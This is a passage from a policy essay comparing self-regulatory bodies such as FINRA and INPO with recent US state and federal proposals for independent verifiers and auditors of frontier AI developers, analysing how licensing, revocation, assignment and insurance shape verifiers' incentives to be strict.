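FINRA has recently moved toward lighter regulation, even though it does not have to compete for clients. Its disciplinary actions fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). FINRA also refunded $150 million in fees to its members.

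FINRA's progress report (2026) says its reform program lengthens the interval between routine examinations from four years to six for certain lower-risk firms. If misconduct is equally likely to start at any point in the cycle, the average wait for the next examination rises from two years to three. FINRA also now tells firms which quarter to expect an examination in, lets them correct more problems informally, and has cut its requests for data.

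FINRA's case for these changes is reasonable. FINRA still monitors the firms on the longer cycle, can examine them sooner, and spends the time saved on riskier firms. Advance notice does less harm here than it did at PIP's factory, because years of trading records are harder to hide than drums of silicone. The drop in disciplinary cases could also reflect fewer violations, and there are fewer firms than there used to be.

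But InvestmentNews ties the decline to the Trump administration's retreat from regulation, and the timing fits. A single body answers to its members and its supervisor. If both want less enforcement, there is no stricter rival to find the violations it now misses. FINRA has commissioned an external review of its enforcement program, which its board discussed in June 2026 (FINRA 2026). A review can test whether staff handled their cases well, but there are no inspections by a second body to compare with FINRA's.

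The SEC's oversight of FINRA also has gaps. GAO, which audits that oversight, reported in 2012 that the SEC had paid more attention to FINRA's inspection and enforcement work than to its governance and executive pay. At the time, FINRA had no regular process for checking whether old rules still worked. It later started one, and its current changes to the rulebook came from a similar review.

Nobody knows how much misconduct there would be if brokers could choose among several SROs. The nearest comparison is with investment advisers, whom the SEC or the states inspect directly. In recent years the SEC has examined only about 10% to 15% of its advisers annually, so FINRA examines its firms two or three times as often. This is weaker evidence that FINRA gets better results, because advisers and brokers do different work. FINRA's higher examination rate may also come more from its funding than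 from its being the only body of its kind, since it can raise its own fees while the SEC's budget depends on Congress.

### Can Congress give this power to a private body?

A broker that FINRA expels has to close. Opponents argue that this power makes FINRA unconstitutional whether a court treats it as part of the government or as private. If it is part of the government, they say, its officials must be appointed as the Constitution requires, and its targets have constitutional rights, including due process. If it is private, Congress has given it government power without enough supervision, which violates the private nondelegation doctrine.

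Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, has pressed both arguments furthest. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* recounts the dispute. FINRA accused Alpine in 2019 of misusing customers' assets and charging unreasonable fees. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the firm to stop these practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, and Alpine went to court that October. In April 2023 FINRA began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging that it had violated the order more than 35,000 times.

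In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. Notice & Comment explains that expulsion differs from other penalties because a later victory cannot bring the business back. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) reports that the court did not decide whether FINRA's officials need a constitutional appointment. FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before expulsion, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

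The remaining questions went back to the trial judge, Beryl Howell, who dismissed the whole suit in April 2026. She held that FINRA is a private organization and that the SEC supervises it closely enough. She also ruled that she had no jurisdiction over the claim that firms facing FINRA's penalties have a right to a jury, Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

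The jury question has gone further in the case of Eric Smith, whom FINRA had penalized. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, denied his petition in March 2026 (State Bar of Michigan, *e-Journal Summary*, 2026). His lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance say most of the panel thought the SEC had probably violated his right to a jury, but could not help him because he had not raised the point with the SEC (*NCLA Seeks Sixth Circuit Rehearing of Jury-Trial Challenge Against SEC and FINRA*, 2026). The court refused a rehearing in July (Bantz, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*, 2026). In October a penalized broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to fine, arguing that going to the SEC first would have been futile (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

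Judge Howell's reasoning depends on SEC review, which can be very slow. The broker Frank Black spent ten years in proceedings at FINRA and the SEC, according to *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026), by the New Civil Liberties Alliance. The group, which campaigns against agency power, also says that the SEC took ten years to rule on penalties that the New York Stock Exchange had imposed on Lek Securities. The judges who heard Lek's case in October 2026 seemed unmoved by the complaint about delay, according to Foretek's *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (2026). Still, the D.C. Circuit found in July 2026 that the SEC had not properly explained why it rejected a 2021 request to change three FINRA rules (Orrick, *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge*, 2026).

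An appeal that takes even one year would be worthless to a developer whose model will be out of date by then. Harm can also begin before there is a decision to appeal. Shumaker's *FINRA Under Fire* (2026) reports that Boustead Securities, which sued FINRA in April 2026, says the mere announcement of a FINRA complaint can cut a firm off from the market. An AI body that publicly called a model unsafe would have a similar effect on customers and investors.

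Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper in which the legal scholar Kevin Frazier considers how an AI version of FINRA would fare. He thinks the government's lack of expertise and speed is a serious argument for giving authority to private experts. But he warns that supporters of self-regulation may not fully acknowledge its history of recurring failures and the constitutional obstacles to it.

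An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that Congress greatly increased the SEC's control over SROs in 1975 because they had performed unevenly. Close control makes a private regulator more lawful but brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the regulator was supposed to avoid. The article instead proposes several smaller bodies, such as one for cybersecurity and one for biological risks, each under an existing agency. Only government could decide to punish a developer or block a release.

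This proposal would only partly preserve competition, although the article presents it as a way to do so. A cybersecurity body and a biology body would do different jobs, so each would have a monopoly in its own field unless the agency licensed a second one. The better part of the proposal is to leave blocking decisions to government, which would work with one private body or with many.

*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because it exercises executive power without properly appointed officers, and that a similar regulator for AI would be too. Judge Howell rejected this argument, but no appeals court has settled it. Morgan wrote the paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against regulation.

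If Morgan is right, Congress could avoid the problem with a structure it has used before. In 2002 it created a private, nonprofit board to oversee company auditors and had the SEC appoint the members. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must also be able to dismiss them freely, but otherwise let the board continue. An AI body with this structure would be legally safer than one modeled on FINRA. But the industry would lose the power to elect part of the board, and officials could replace members who displeased them.

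### A club of nuclear operators

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who had never received a useful warning about the first event, misread the same kind of failure, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979.

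Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes engineers and managers on loan from other companies, watches the staff at work, looks for weaknesses and suggests fixes. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public never sees the reports or the ratings.

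The chief executives do see the ratings. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO's president gathered them once a year and showed them each company's score by name. An executive with a poorly rated plant had to face colleagues who knew that an accident there could close their reactors too. They also stood to lose money, because after a serious accident at any plant, federal law makes the owners of all the others contribute to the compensation, currently more than $150 million per reactor.

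Insurance adds a smaller and more regular penalty. The companies own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums, so a bad rating costs a company money even if it has no accident. The members have good reason to want strict ratings, because they pay for one another's accidents.

Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor discipline at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its managers, and the chairman and president left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the NRC's backing.

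The NRC licenses reactors, keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can close one. INPO has no such power, but it can press a company to do better than the law requires. The NRC also relies on INPO's accreditation of training programs, much as Medicare relies on hospital accreditors. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit allowed the NRC to keep secret the INPO reports it receives. INPO says that staff would be less candid if the public could read them. That is plausible, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO's ratings are honest.

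### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors became much safer and more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. The number of events that the NRC classed as significant fell by more than 90% between the mid-1980s and 2000. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000.

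INPO probably deserves part of the credit, since it spread operating lessons between companies that had previously learned alone. Its share is impossible to measure because every company joined at about the same time. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, crews gained experience, and owners closed some of their worst plants. Money mattered too, since a company that loses money whenever its reactor stops has its own reasons to run it carefully. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Catherine Hausman, 2014) examines plants sold to companies that earned more when the reactor kept running. It finds that safety did not get worse after the sales and that some measures improved.

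INPO has also missed serious problems. In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had given the early warning in 1977, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the coolant. The corrosion had taken years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant put off an inspection partly to spare its owner the cost.

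In Japan, peer review without a strong regulator did not prevent the Fukushima accident of 2011. The country's nuclear companies belonged to a national institute and to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, founded in 1989 on similar lines to INPO. The world association had reviewed plants only about once every six years, and shortened this to four after the accident. A parliamentary commission blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The comparison with the United States proves little by itself, because Japan's companies faced a far larger tsunami than any American plant has, but it is consistent with what Rees found at Peach Bottom.

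### Which conditions AI would share

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, another presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO. It saw that this would be harder than it had been in the nuclear industry, because oil companies competed with one another, guarded their technical secrets and used more varied equipment, difficulties that AI developers share.

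| Condition | Brokers and FINRA | Reactor operators and INPO | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | About 3,200 | A few dozen | A handful |
| Does one firm's disaster threaten the others? | Slightly | Yes | Probably |
| Do the firms compete directly? | Yes | Hardly, in 1979 | Yes |
| Do experts agree on good practice? | Largely | Largely | Not yet |
| Who can stop a dangerous activity? | SEC and FINRA | NRC | Still in dispute |
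| Does a bad inspection raise insurance costs? | Rarely | Yes | Not as a rule |

Peer pressure works better in a small group. Five chief executives can all meet in one room, and a bad rating for any of them would be easy to notice. They also all have something to lose if one company's model causes a disaster, because governments would probably restrict every company.

When INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, was founded in 1979, most electricity companies were regional monopolies. A utility in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Pennsylvania how it had fixed a valve. An AI developer that explained its safety methods might reveal to competitors how it trains its models, and it might welcome a delay to a rival's release. INPO relies heavily on reviewers on loan from other utilities, but an AI institute would find it hard to use reviewers from competing developers. It would need permanent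 inspectors, and perhaps lawyers to make sure that meetings of chief executives did not lead to agreements to limit competition.

Having few members also makes a self-regulatory body less independent. FINRA has so many members that none can deprive it of the money it needs. By contrast, the SEC's 2004 paper reports that one firm paid 47% of the National Stock Exchange's transaction charges in 2003. If five AI developers of equal size funded a body, each would pay 20% of its budget, and if one were much larger than the others, its share could approach 47%. Fixed charges set by law would stop a member from withholding money, but members could still lobby the supervisor together to cut the budget. Reserving board seats for smaller firms, as FINRA does, would help little when there are hardly any.

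An AI institute could copy INPO's link to insurance more easily, provided that insurers were willing to cover AI disasters and had some basis for pricing them. It could not fill the NRC's role. INPO never decided whether a reactor could run, so its record is evidence for adding a private inspector to a public regulator that can shut a plant down, and offers very little support for relying on a private body alone.

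## What AI laws and proposals have chosen

American lawmakers have mostly chosen several verifiers over one. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and California has set up a voluntary system of designated verifiers. Connecticut will try out up to five verifiers, and the main federal bill would license every verifier that qualifies. In all these schemes, the developer picks its own verifier. AI companies and people within the Trump administration have proposed a single body, but none of their plans has become law.

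### Licensing as a cure for laxity

Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue for competition in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), a new version of their 2023 paper. They think governments know too little about AI to write good technical rules, and that companies left to regulate themselves will not answer to the public. They propose regulatory markets, the kind Bova and colleagues simulated, in which government sets targets such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Licensed private regulators decide how companies should meet those targets, and compete to find methods that work and cost less.

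A company that only wants permission to operate would prefer a lax regulator. Hadfield and Clark rely on licensing to keep regulators strict, because a regulator whose clients miss the government's targets loses its license and therefore its whole business.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary system of private certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government would license private bodies to write safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing its models. Government could revoke the license of a body that ignores its members' violations. Those members would presumably lose their protection, which gives developers a reason to avoid a body that seems likely to lose its license.

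Both arguments depend on government noticing that a private regulator has become lax, and catastrophes are too rare to reveal this. Suppose two regulators have two clients each. Each of the careful regulator's clients has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each of the lax regulator's clients has a 2% chance. The careful regulator has a 90% chance of a clean record after five years, and the lax one has an 82% chance, so a supervisor could not tell them apart by their records. A supervisor could tell them apart if they regulated self-driving cars, because a large fleet has enough minor accidents in a few months to show a difference.

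A supervisor of AI verifiers therefore needs evidence that arrives before a disaster, such as near misses, repeated tests or flaws that it has planted itself. (Bova and colleagues' simulation assumed this problem away.)

Under Ball's plan, the value of protection from lawsuits also limits how strict any private body can be. If the protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, the developer will accept standards that cost it up to that much and leave if they cost more. A developer that expects never to lose a lawsuit has little reason to join.

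### California's voluntary verifiers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this subject on 9 September 2026. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate IVOs. The law sets no limit on their number. Applicants must show that their staff are competent and describe the benchmarks and methods they would use. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

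No developer has to hire an IVO. The announcement from sponsor Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.

Earlier versions offered developers a large reward for taking part. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the Attorney General would at first have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. If someone sued a certified developer for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The legislature removed this presumption, which was close to Ball's exchange. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but does not have to accept its conclusion, so descriptions of SB 813 as a liability shield are out of date.

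This leaves a voluntary market. Lerner and Tirole expect verifiers in this kind of market not to compete by lowering their standards, because a lenient verifier's approval would not persuade a customer, an insurer or a court. The weakness is that a developer with something to hide can stay out.

An intermediate version of the bill would have given strict verifiers a better way to attract clients. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have published two sets of standards, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for systems that substantially exceed the minimum. Customers could then have seen which systems met the higher standard. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two sets of standards.

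An IVO can lose its designation for failure to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity, objectivity or competence. The agency must consider these grounds when it writes the detailed procedures. None of them refers directly to whether the systems the IVO approved turned out to be safe, which is the test that Hadfield and Clark's argument depends on.

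The other law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Applicants supply information about themselves and their methods and pay a fee, but they do not have to pass a test of competence. Instead, the agency relies on its power to remove auditors for any violation, after notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

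To keep auditors independent, AB 1405 also bars them from examining their own work or having a financial interest that would impair their judgment. An employee who had material responsibility for something at a developer may not audit it there for the next 12 months. The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred them from doing so for a year after the audit, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job only during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. That is a serious gap because developers are probably among the best-paying employers in the field.

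Licensed accountants satisfy most of the independence rules by following their profession's own standards, and the California Board of Accountancy, not the agency, investigates complaints against them. Two auditors doing the same work can therefore answer to different supervisors. If the accountancy board is more lenient, companies will have a reason to prefer accountants.

The agency also will not automatically see what auditors find. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the client and keep the supporting documents for ten years. The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint, but the law does not provide for routine re-checks of the kind that exposed false readings in Gujarat.

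SB 813 lets an IVO accept "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. That condition rules out the crudest bribes, but a market rate can also be too low to pay for a proper audit, as it was in Gujarat. California could ask IVOs to report their hours and costs as well as their sources of funding, which would show whether any of them charged too little to do the work properly.

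The September laws leave verification voluntary and let developers choose their verifier. Newsom's expert report of November 2026 proposes making verification mandatory and possibly having the state assign verifiers.

### Five verifiers in Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs to assess any AI model, not only frontier models. The pilot program runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031, and participation is voluntary for developers.

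Each applicant must name the harms it will guard against, propose its own definition of acceptable risk, propose measurable targets, and explain how it will check them. The five IVOs could therefore apply five different standards and compete on them. One might accept a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice once in 10,000 conversations, while another insists on once in a million. Developers would have a reason to prefer the first, unless the department rejects its definition or customers take the number into account.

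An earlier version of the pilot gave the state more influence. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026), the commissioner would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each IVO, setting the IVO's minimum standards for verification and auditing. In the final act, each IVO sets those standards itself, although the department still has to approve its application.

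Developers get a modest legal benefit. If a private plaintiff sues over an injury or property damage, the developer can show the court its verification, provided the IVO was approved to check for that kind of harm. The developer can't use verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a required correction.

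Connecticut's rules on revocation are better than California's in one respect. The commissioner can suspend or remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the type of harm the program was meant to prevent, and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. An accident alone isn't enough, which is sensible because a careful verifier will sometimes be unlucky. The commissioner can also remove an IVO whose checks are ineffective or misleading, or whose participation is no longer in the public interest. That last ground is very broad, which helps a commissioner who suspects laxity but cannot prove it, but also exposes a strict IVO to pressure from an unfriendly commissioner.

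The cap of five limits how many organizations the department has to supervise within its existing budget. It also keeps the clients from being spread across many tiny verifiers, each with little to lose.

The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, at most 15 months after the pilot starts. By then it may know how many developers took part, what they paid and whether they favored the IVO with the loosest targets, but it will almost certainly not know which IVO best prevents serious harm. It could learn more by having a second IVO reassess some verified models without the first IVO's knowledge and comparing the results.

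### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois made outside audits compulsory. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the developer must also retain an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

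The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the act and whether its internal controls are good enough to keep it compliant. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety, and the act also covers conflicts of interest and publication of the report. According to DLA Piper (2026), the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The law firms mention no state license for auditors in their summaries, so Illinois apparently has no license it could revoke if an auditor were too lenient.

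An audit of compliance can also favor a vague framework over a demanding one. A developer that promises to test every model for 200 hours fails if it tests for 190, while one that promises "appropriate" testing may pass after 20, even if the auditor correctly applies the standard it was given. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examinations of a model's risks and mitigations, so their effect will depend heavily on which reading auditors adopt.

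Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts without either breaking the rule.

### Two layers of checking in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill separates compliance from safety more clearly. U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It sorts these companies by their revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months.

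| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

Every developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers in higher tiers also have the duties of every tier below theirs. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

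The yearly compliance audit resembles Illinois's. The developer hires the auditor, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor needs no license and checks whether the developer substantially followed its own framework, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would limit how vague they can be.

An IVO has the harder task of judging whether the framework and the developer's other precautions are adequate, which the bill defines as enough to make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This leaves the IVO a lot of discretion. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $4 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $40 billion. An IVO that values the model's benefits at $60 billion can pass it, but one that values them at $20 billion has to fail it. A developer would therefore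 have good reason to ask IVOs how they estimate benefits before hiring one.

To get a license, an applicant submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks, methods, staff and procedures for correcting problems. The Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The bill does not limit the number of licenses. It leaves detailed rules on IVOs' conflicts of interest and funding to regulation, so its explicit ban on fees that depend on the result covers only compliance auditors.

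### How an IVO would work

A very large developer must give its IVO access to the records, staff and systems it needs, without redactions. The IVO reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to sign an opinion on whether those corrections are adequate. If new information overturns an earlier favorable finding, the IVO must report that within seven days.

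Simultaneous reporting would prevent a developer from suppressing a finished report the way issuers can suppress a bad rating in the model by Bolton and colleagues. The developer could still argue over a draft, because section 5 of the bill, which covers IVOs, does not forbid an IVO from showing one to its client.

An IVO cannot block a release, but it must refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. This leaves coercion to the government and so avoids much of the constitutional trouble that FINRA has had over its power to expel brokers.

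The Under Secretary can also order an additional assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Of the provisions in these laws and bills, this is the closest to the re-checks that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. But the bill sets no minimum number of repeat assessments, so the Under Secretary would not have to order any. Section 5 also does not limit how often developers can switch IVOs or require them to disclose which others they have approached or dismissed. A public record of these approaches and dismissals would help expose certificate shopping.

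### A license that government must revoke

The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules that make revocation of an IVO's license mandatory on any of six findings: a materially misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, obsolete methods, a breach of the duties in section 5, or verified models that fail to achieve acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk. The last finding does not require an actual disaster, so the Under Secretary could act on the results of a repeated assessment.

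When a verified model falls short, an IVO can keep its license only if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and the model fell short because the developer did not carry out that remedy. An IVO that missed the danger has no defense, even if it used the best methods available.

This gives IVOs a strong reason to investigate thoroughly, but also a reason to list every weakness they can imagine. A report with 200 recommendations protects the IVO, but the developer can't tell from it which five matter. The signed opinion limits this somewhat, because the IVO has to decide whether the developer's response is adequate, not just list weaknesses.

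Even with compulsory revocation, a supervisor could keep a certifier it cannot spare. The duty to revoke arises only after the Under Secretary has made a finding, and an official who needs an IVO can avoid looking for grounds to revoke its license. Section 5 also has no special provision for a developer whose IVO loses its license. The developer would still need a licensed IVO, and the penalty for lacking one is up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The yearly maximum is about 11% of the yearly AI spending of a developer at the $10 billion threshold.

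Losing its license is almost the only penalty an IVO faces. Section 5 sets fines for developers but none for IVOs, and it protects a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it has assessed. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few verifiers would enter the market without this protection, because one with $20 million in yearly revenue would need 50 years of revenue to pay for a $1 billion disaster. But the protection makes the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses more important.

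### Specialists, start dates and a yearly market report

An IVO may subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists. It remains fully responsible for their work, and they must follow the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This lets a small laboratory with expertise only in biological risks take part without having to build the capacity to assess a whole company. The IVO also chooses which specialists assess each model, and it has less reason than the developer to avoid those most likely to find a flaw.

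However, subcontracting can hide shared errors, because three IVOs that hire the same biology laboratory provide only one independent opinion on biology. The licensing plans must name proposed subcontractors, so the Under Secretary could at least spot the overlap.

The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take a client, or 90 days after a developer reaches the top tier, whichever is later. Waiting for a working verifier partly avoids the mistake that Europe and England made. But licensing a single IVO with room for one client starts the one-year period for every very large developer. If no others qualify during that year, the law would unintentionally create a monopoly, and developers would have to wait for its services.

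Under the bill, Congress would receive a yearly report from GAO, its audit office, on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry, and any threats to their independence from the AI industry. GAO would also have to recommend changes to protect that independence. The report would be more useful if it compared how strict the IVOs were, for example by counting how often a second assessment contradicted the first, but the bill does not require this.

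The act would also override much of what the states have done. According to Representative Trahan's office, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for auditing frontier AI, and one of its targets is Illinois's SB 315. A federal compulsory audit law with a licensed second layer would therefore replace a state one. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. According to DLA Piper, a bipartisan discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" also includes federally licensed IVOs that developers would hire.

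### Plans for a single body

Hassabis's plan focuses on testing a model shortly before release, while an IVO under the FRONTIER Act would monitor the whole company between releases, including models it uses only internally. A developer could be subject to both.

Google has proposed a body called "FARO", and press reports attribute another plan to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly intend to set up their own standards body. An industry body like this can start work without waiting for Congress, but it can't compel anyone to join. Most securities dealers, for example, stayed out of the voluntary association of 1936. The developers most likely to stay out of an AI body are those that expect to do badly on its tests.

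But a standards body could write one test protocol and leave the checking to several licensed verifiers, as American laboratories do the checking for electrical equipment. The FRONTIER Act already calls for developers to use widely accepted industry methods in their frameworks, so the body would have an obvious role under that law. The danger is that three companies would be writing a test that their rivals also have to pass, and the antitrust concerns that Fromer raises about certification marks would apply fairly strongly.

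Six companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. No federal law yet licenses auditors for this work or provides for anyone to repeat their tests, so the promised auditor gives the public little reason for confidence unless the companies also publish what the auditor checked and found.

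### The designs side by side

The FRONTIER Act has two rows because its compliance auditors and IVOs follow different rules.

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the standard | Limit on number | How a certifier loses its license |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets (Hadfield and Clark) | Developer | Developer | Government sets outcomes, private regulators choose methods | None | Its clients miss the outcomes |
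| Private governance (Ball) | Developer, if it joins | Developer, presumably | The private body | None | Negligence, such as ignoring violations |
| California SB 813 | Developer, voluntarily | Developer may pay | IVO proposes methods, state sets criteria | None | Conflicts of interest, misrepresentation, poor work or security |
| California AB 1405 | Audited company | Audited company | Recognized industry standards | None | Any violation, after a chance to correct or contest it |
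| Connecticut pilot | Developer, voluntarily | Not specified | Each IVO, with state approval | Five | Ineffective checks, harm that exposes a serious flaw, or the public interest |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | The act and the developer's framework | None mentioned | No license mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Developer's framework, above a federal minimum | None | No license |
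| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer | Developer, evidently | The act, the Under Secretary and the IVO's plan | None | Any of six findings |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody, since there is no choice | Members, if it copies FINRA | The body | One | Not settled |

### The developer as client

Critics of the competitive designs object that the developer both chooses and pays the verifier. Lawmakers have responded with bans on conflicts of interest and on fees that depend on the result. Those bans leave in place the verifier's main incentive to be lenient, which is the prospect of another contract. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report lowers its chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. The harsh report would cost it an expected $1.5 million in the following year alone, even though its fee doesn't depend on the result.

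Longer appointments would help. If a verifier served a fixed term of several years that only the supervisor could end early, the developer could not punish it for one unfavourable report. The supervisor would need to re-check the verifier's work more often towards the end of the term, in case the verifier had grown too close to the developer.

Assignment by the supervisor would go further, but developers can reasonably object to opening their systems to an organization they distrust. As a compromise, the developer could be allowed to reject one candidate. If one of three licensed verifiers is lax, a developer that wants an easy pass will hire it every time under free choice, but will get it only a third of the time under random assignment. If the developer can strike one name before the draw, it will strike a strict verifier and get the lax one half the time. That is worse than pure random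 assignment but far better than free choice, and it would answer most complaints about security.

### Compulsory insurance

An essay from the Institute for Law & AI offers compulsory liability insurance for developers as an alternative. Insurers have to pay for accidents, so they have a reason to find out how likely accidents are. An insurer could hire the verifier itself, as fire insurers once paid for UL's work, and a lenient verdict would then cost the insurer money.

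The size of that incentive depends on how much the policy covers. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and better precautions would cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The insurer would save $10 million a year on average, so it would pay up to that much to have a verifier insist on the precautions. If the disaster would cause $20 billion in damage, the same precautions are worth $200 million a year to society. The insurer saves only a twentieth of that, so it would rationally spend too little on checking.

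Raising the required cover narrows the gap, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to sell. For damage beyond that amount, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that came close to being much worse. Developers and their insurers would then pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster before one happened. But courts would have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, which may be as difficult as the verifier's original judgment. Making developers share the cost of one another's disasters, as reactor owners do, would be simpler and would give them a reason to want strict checks on one another.

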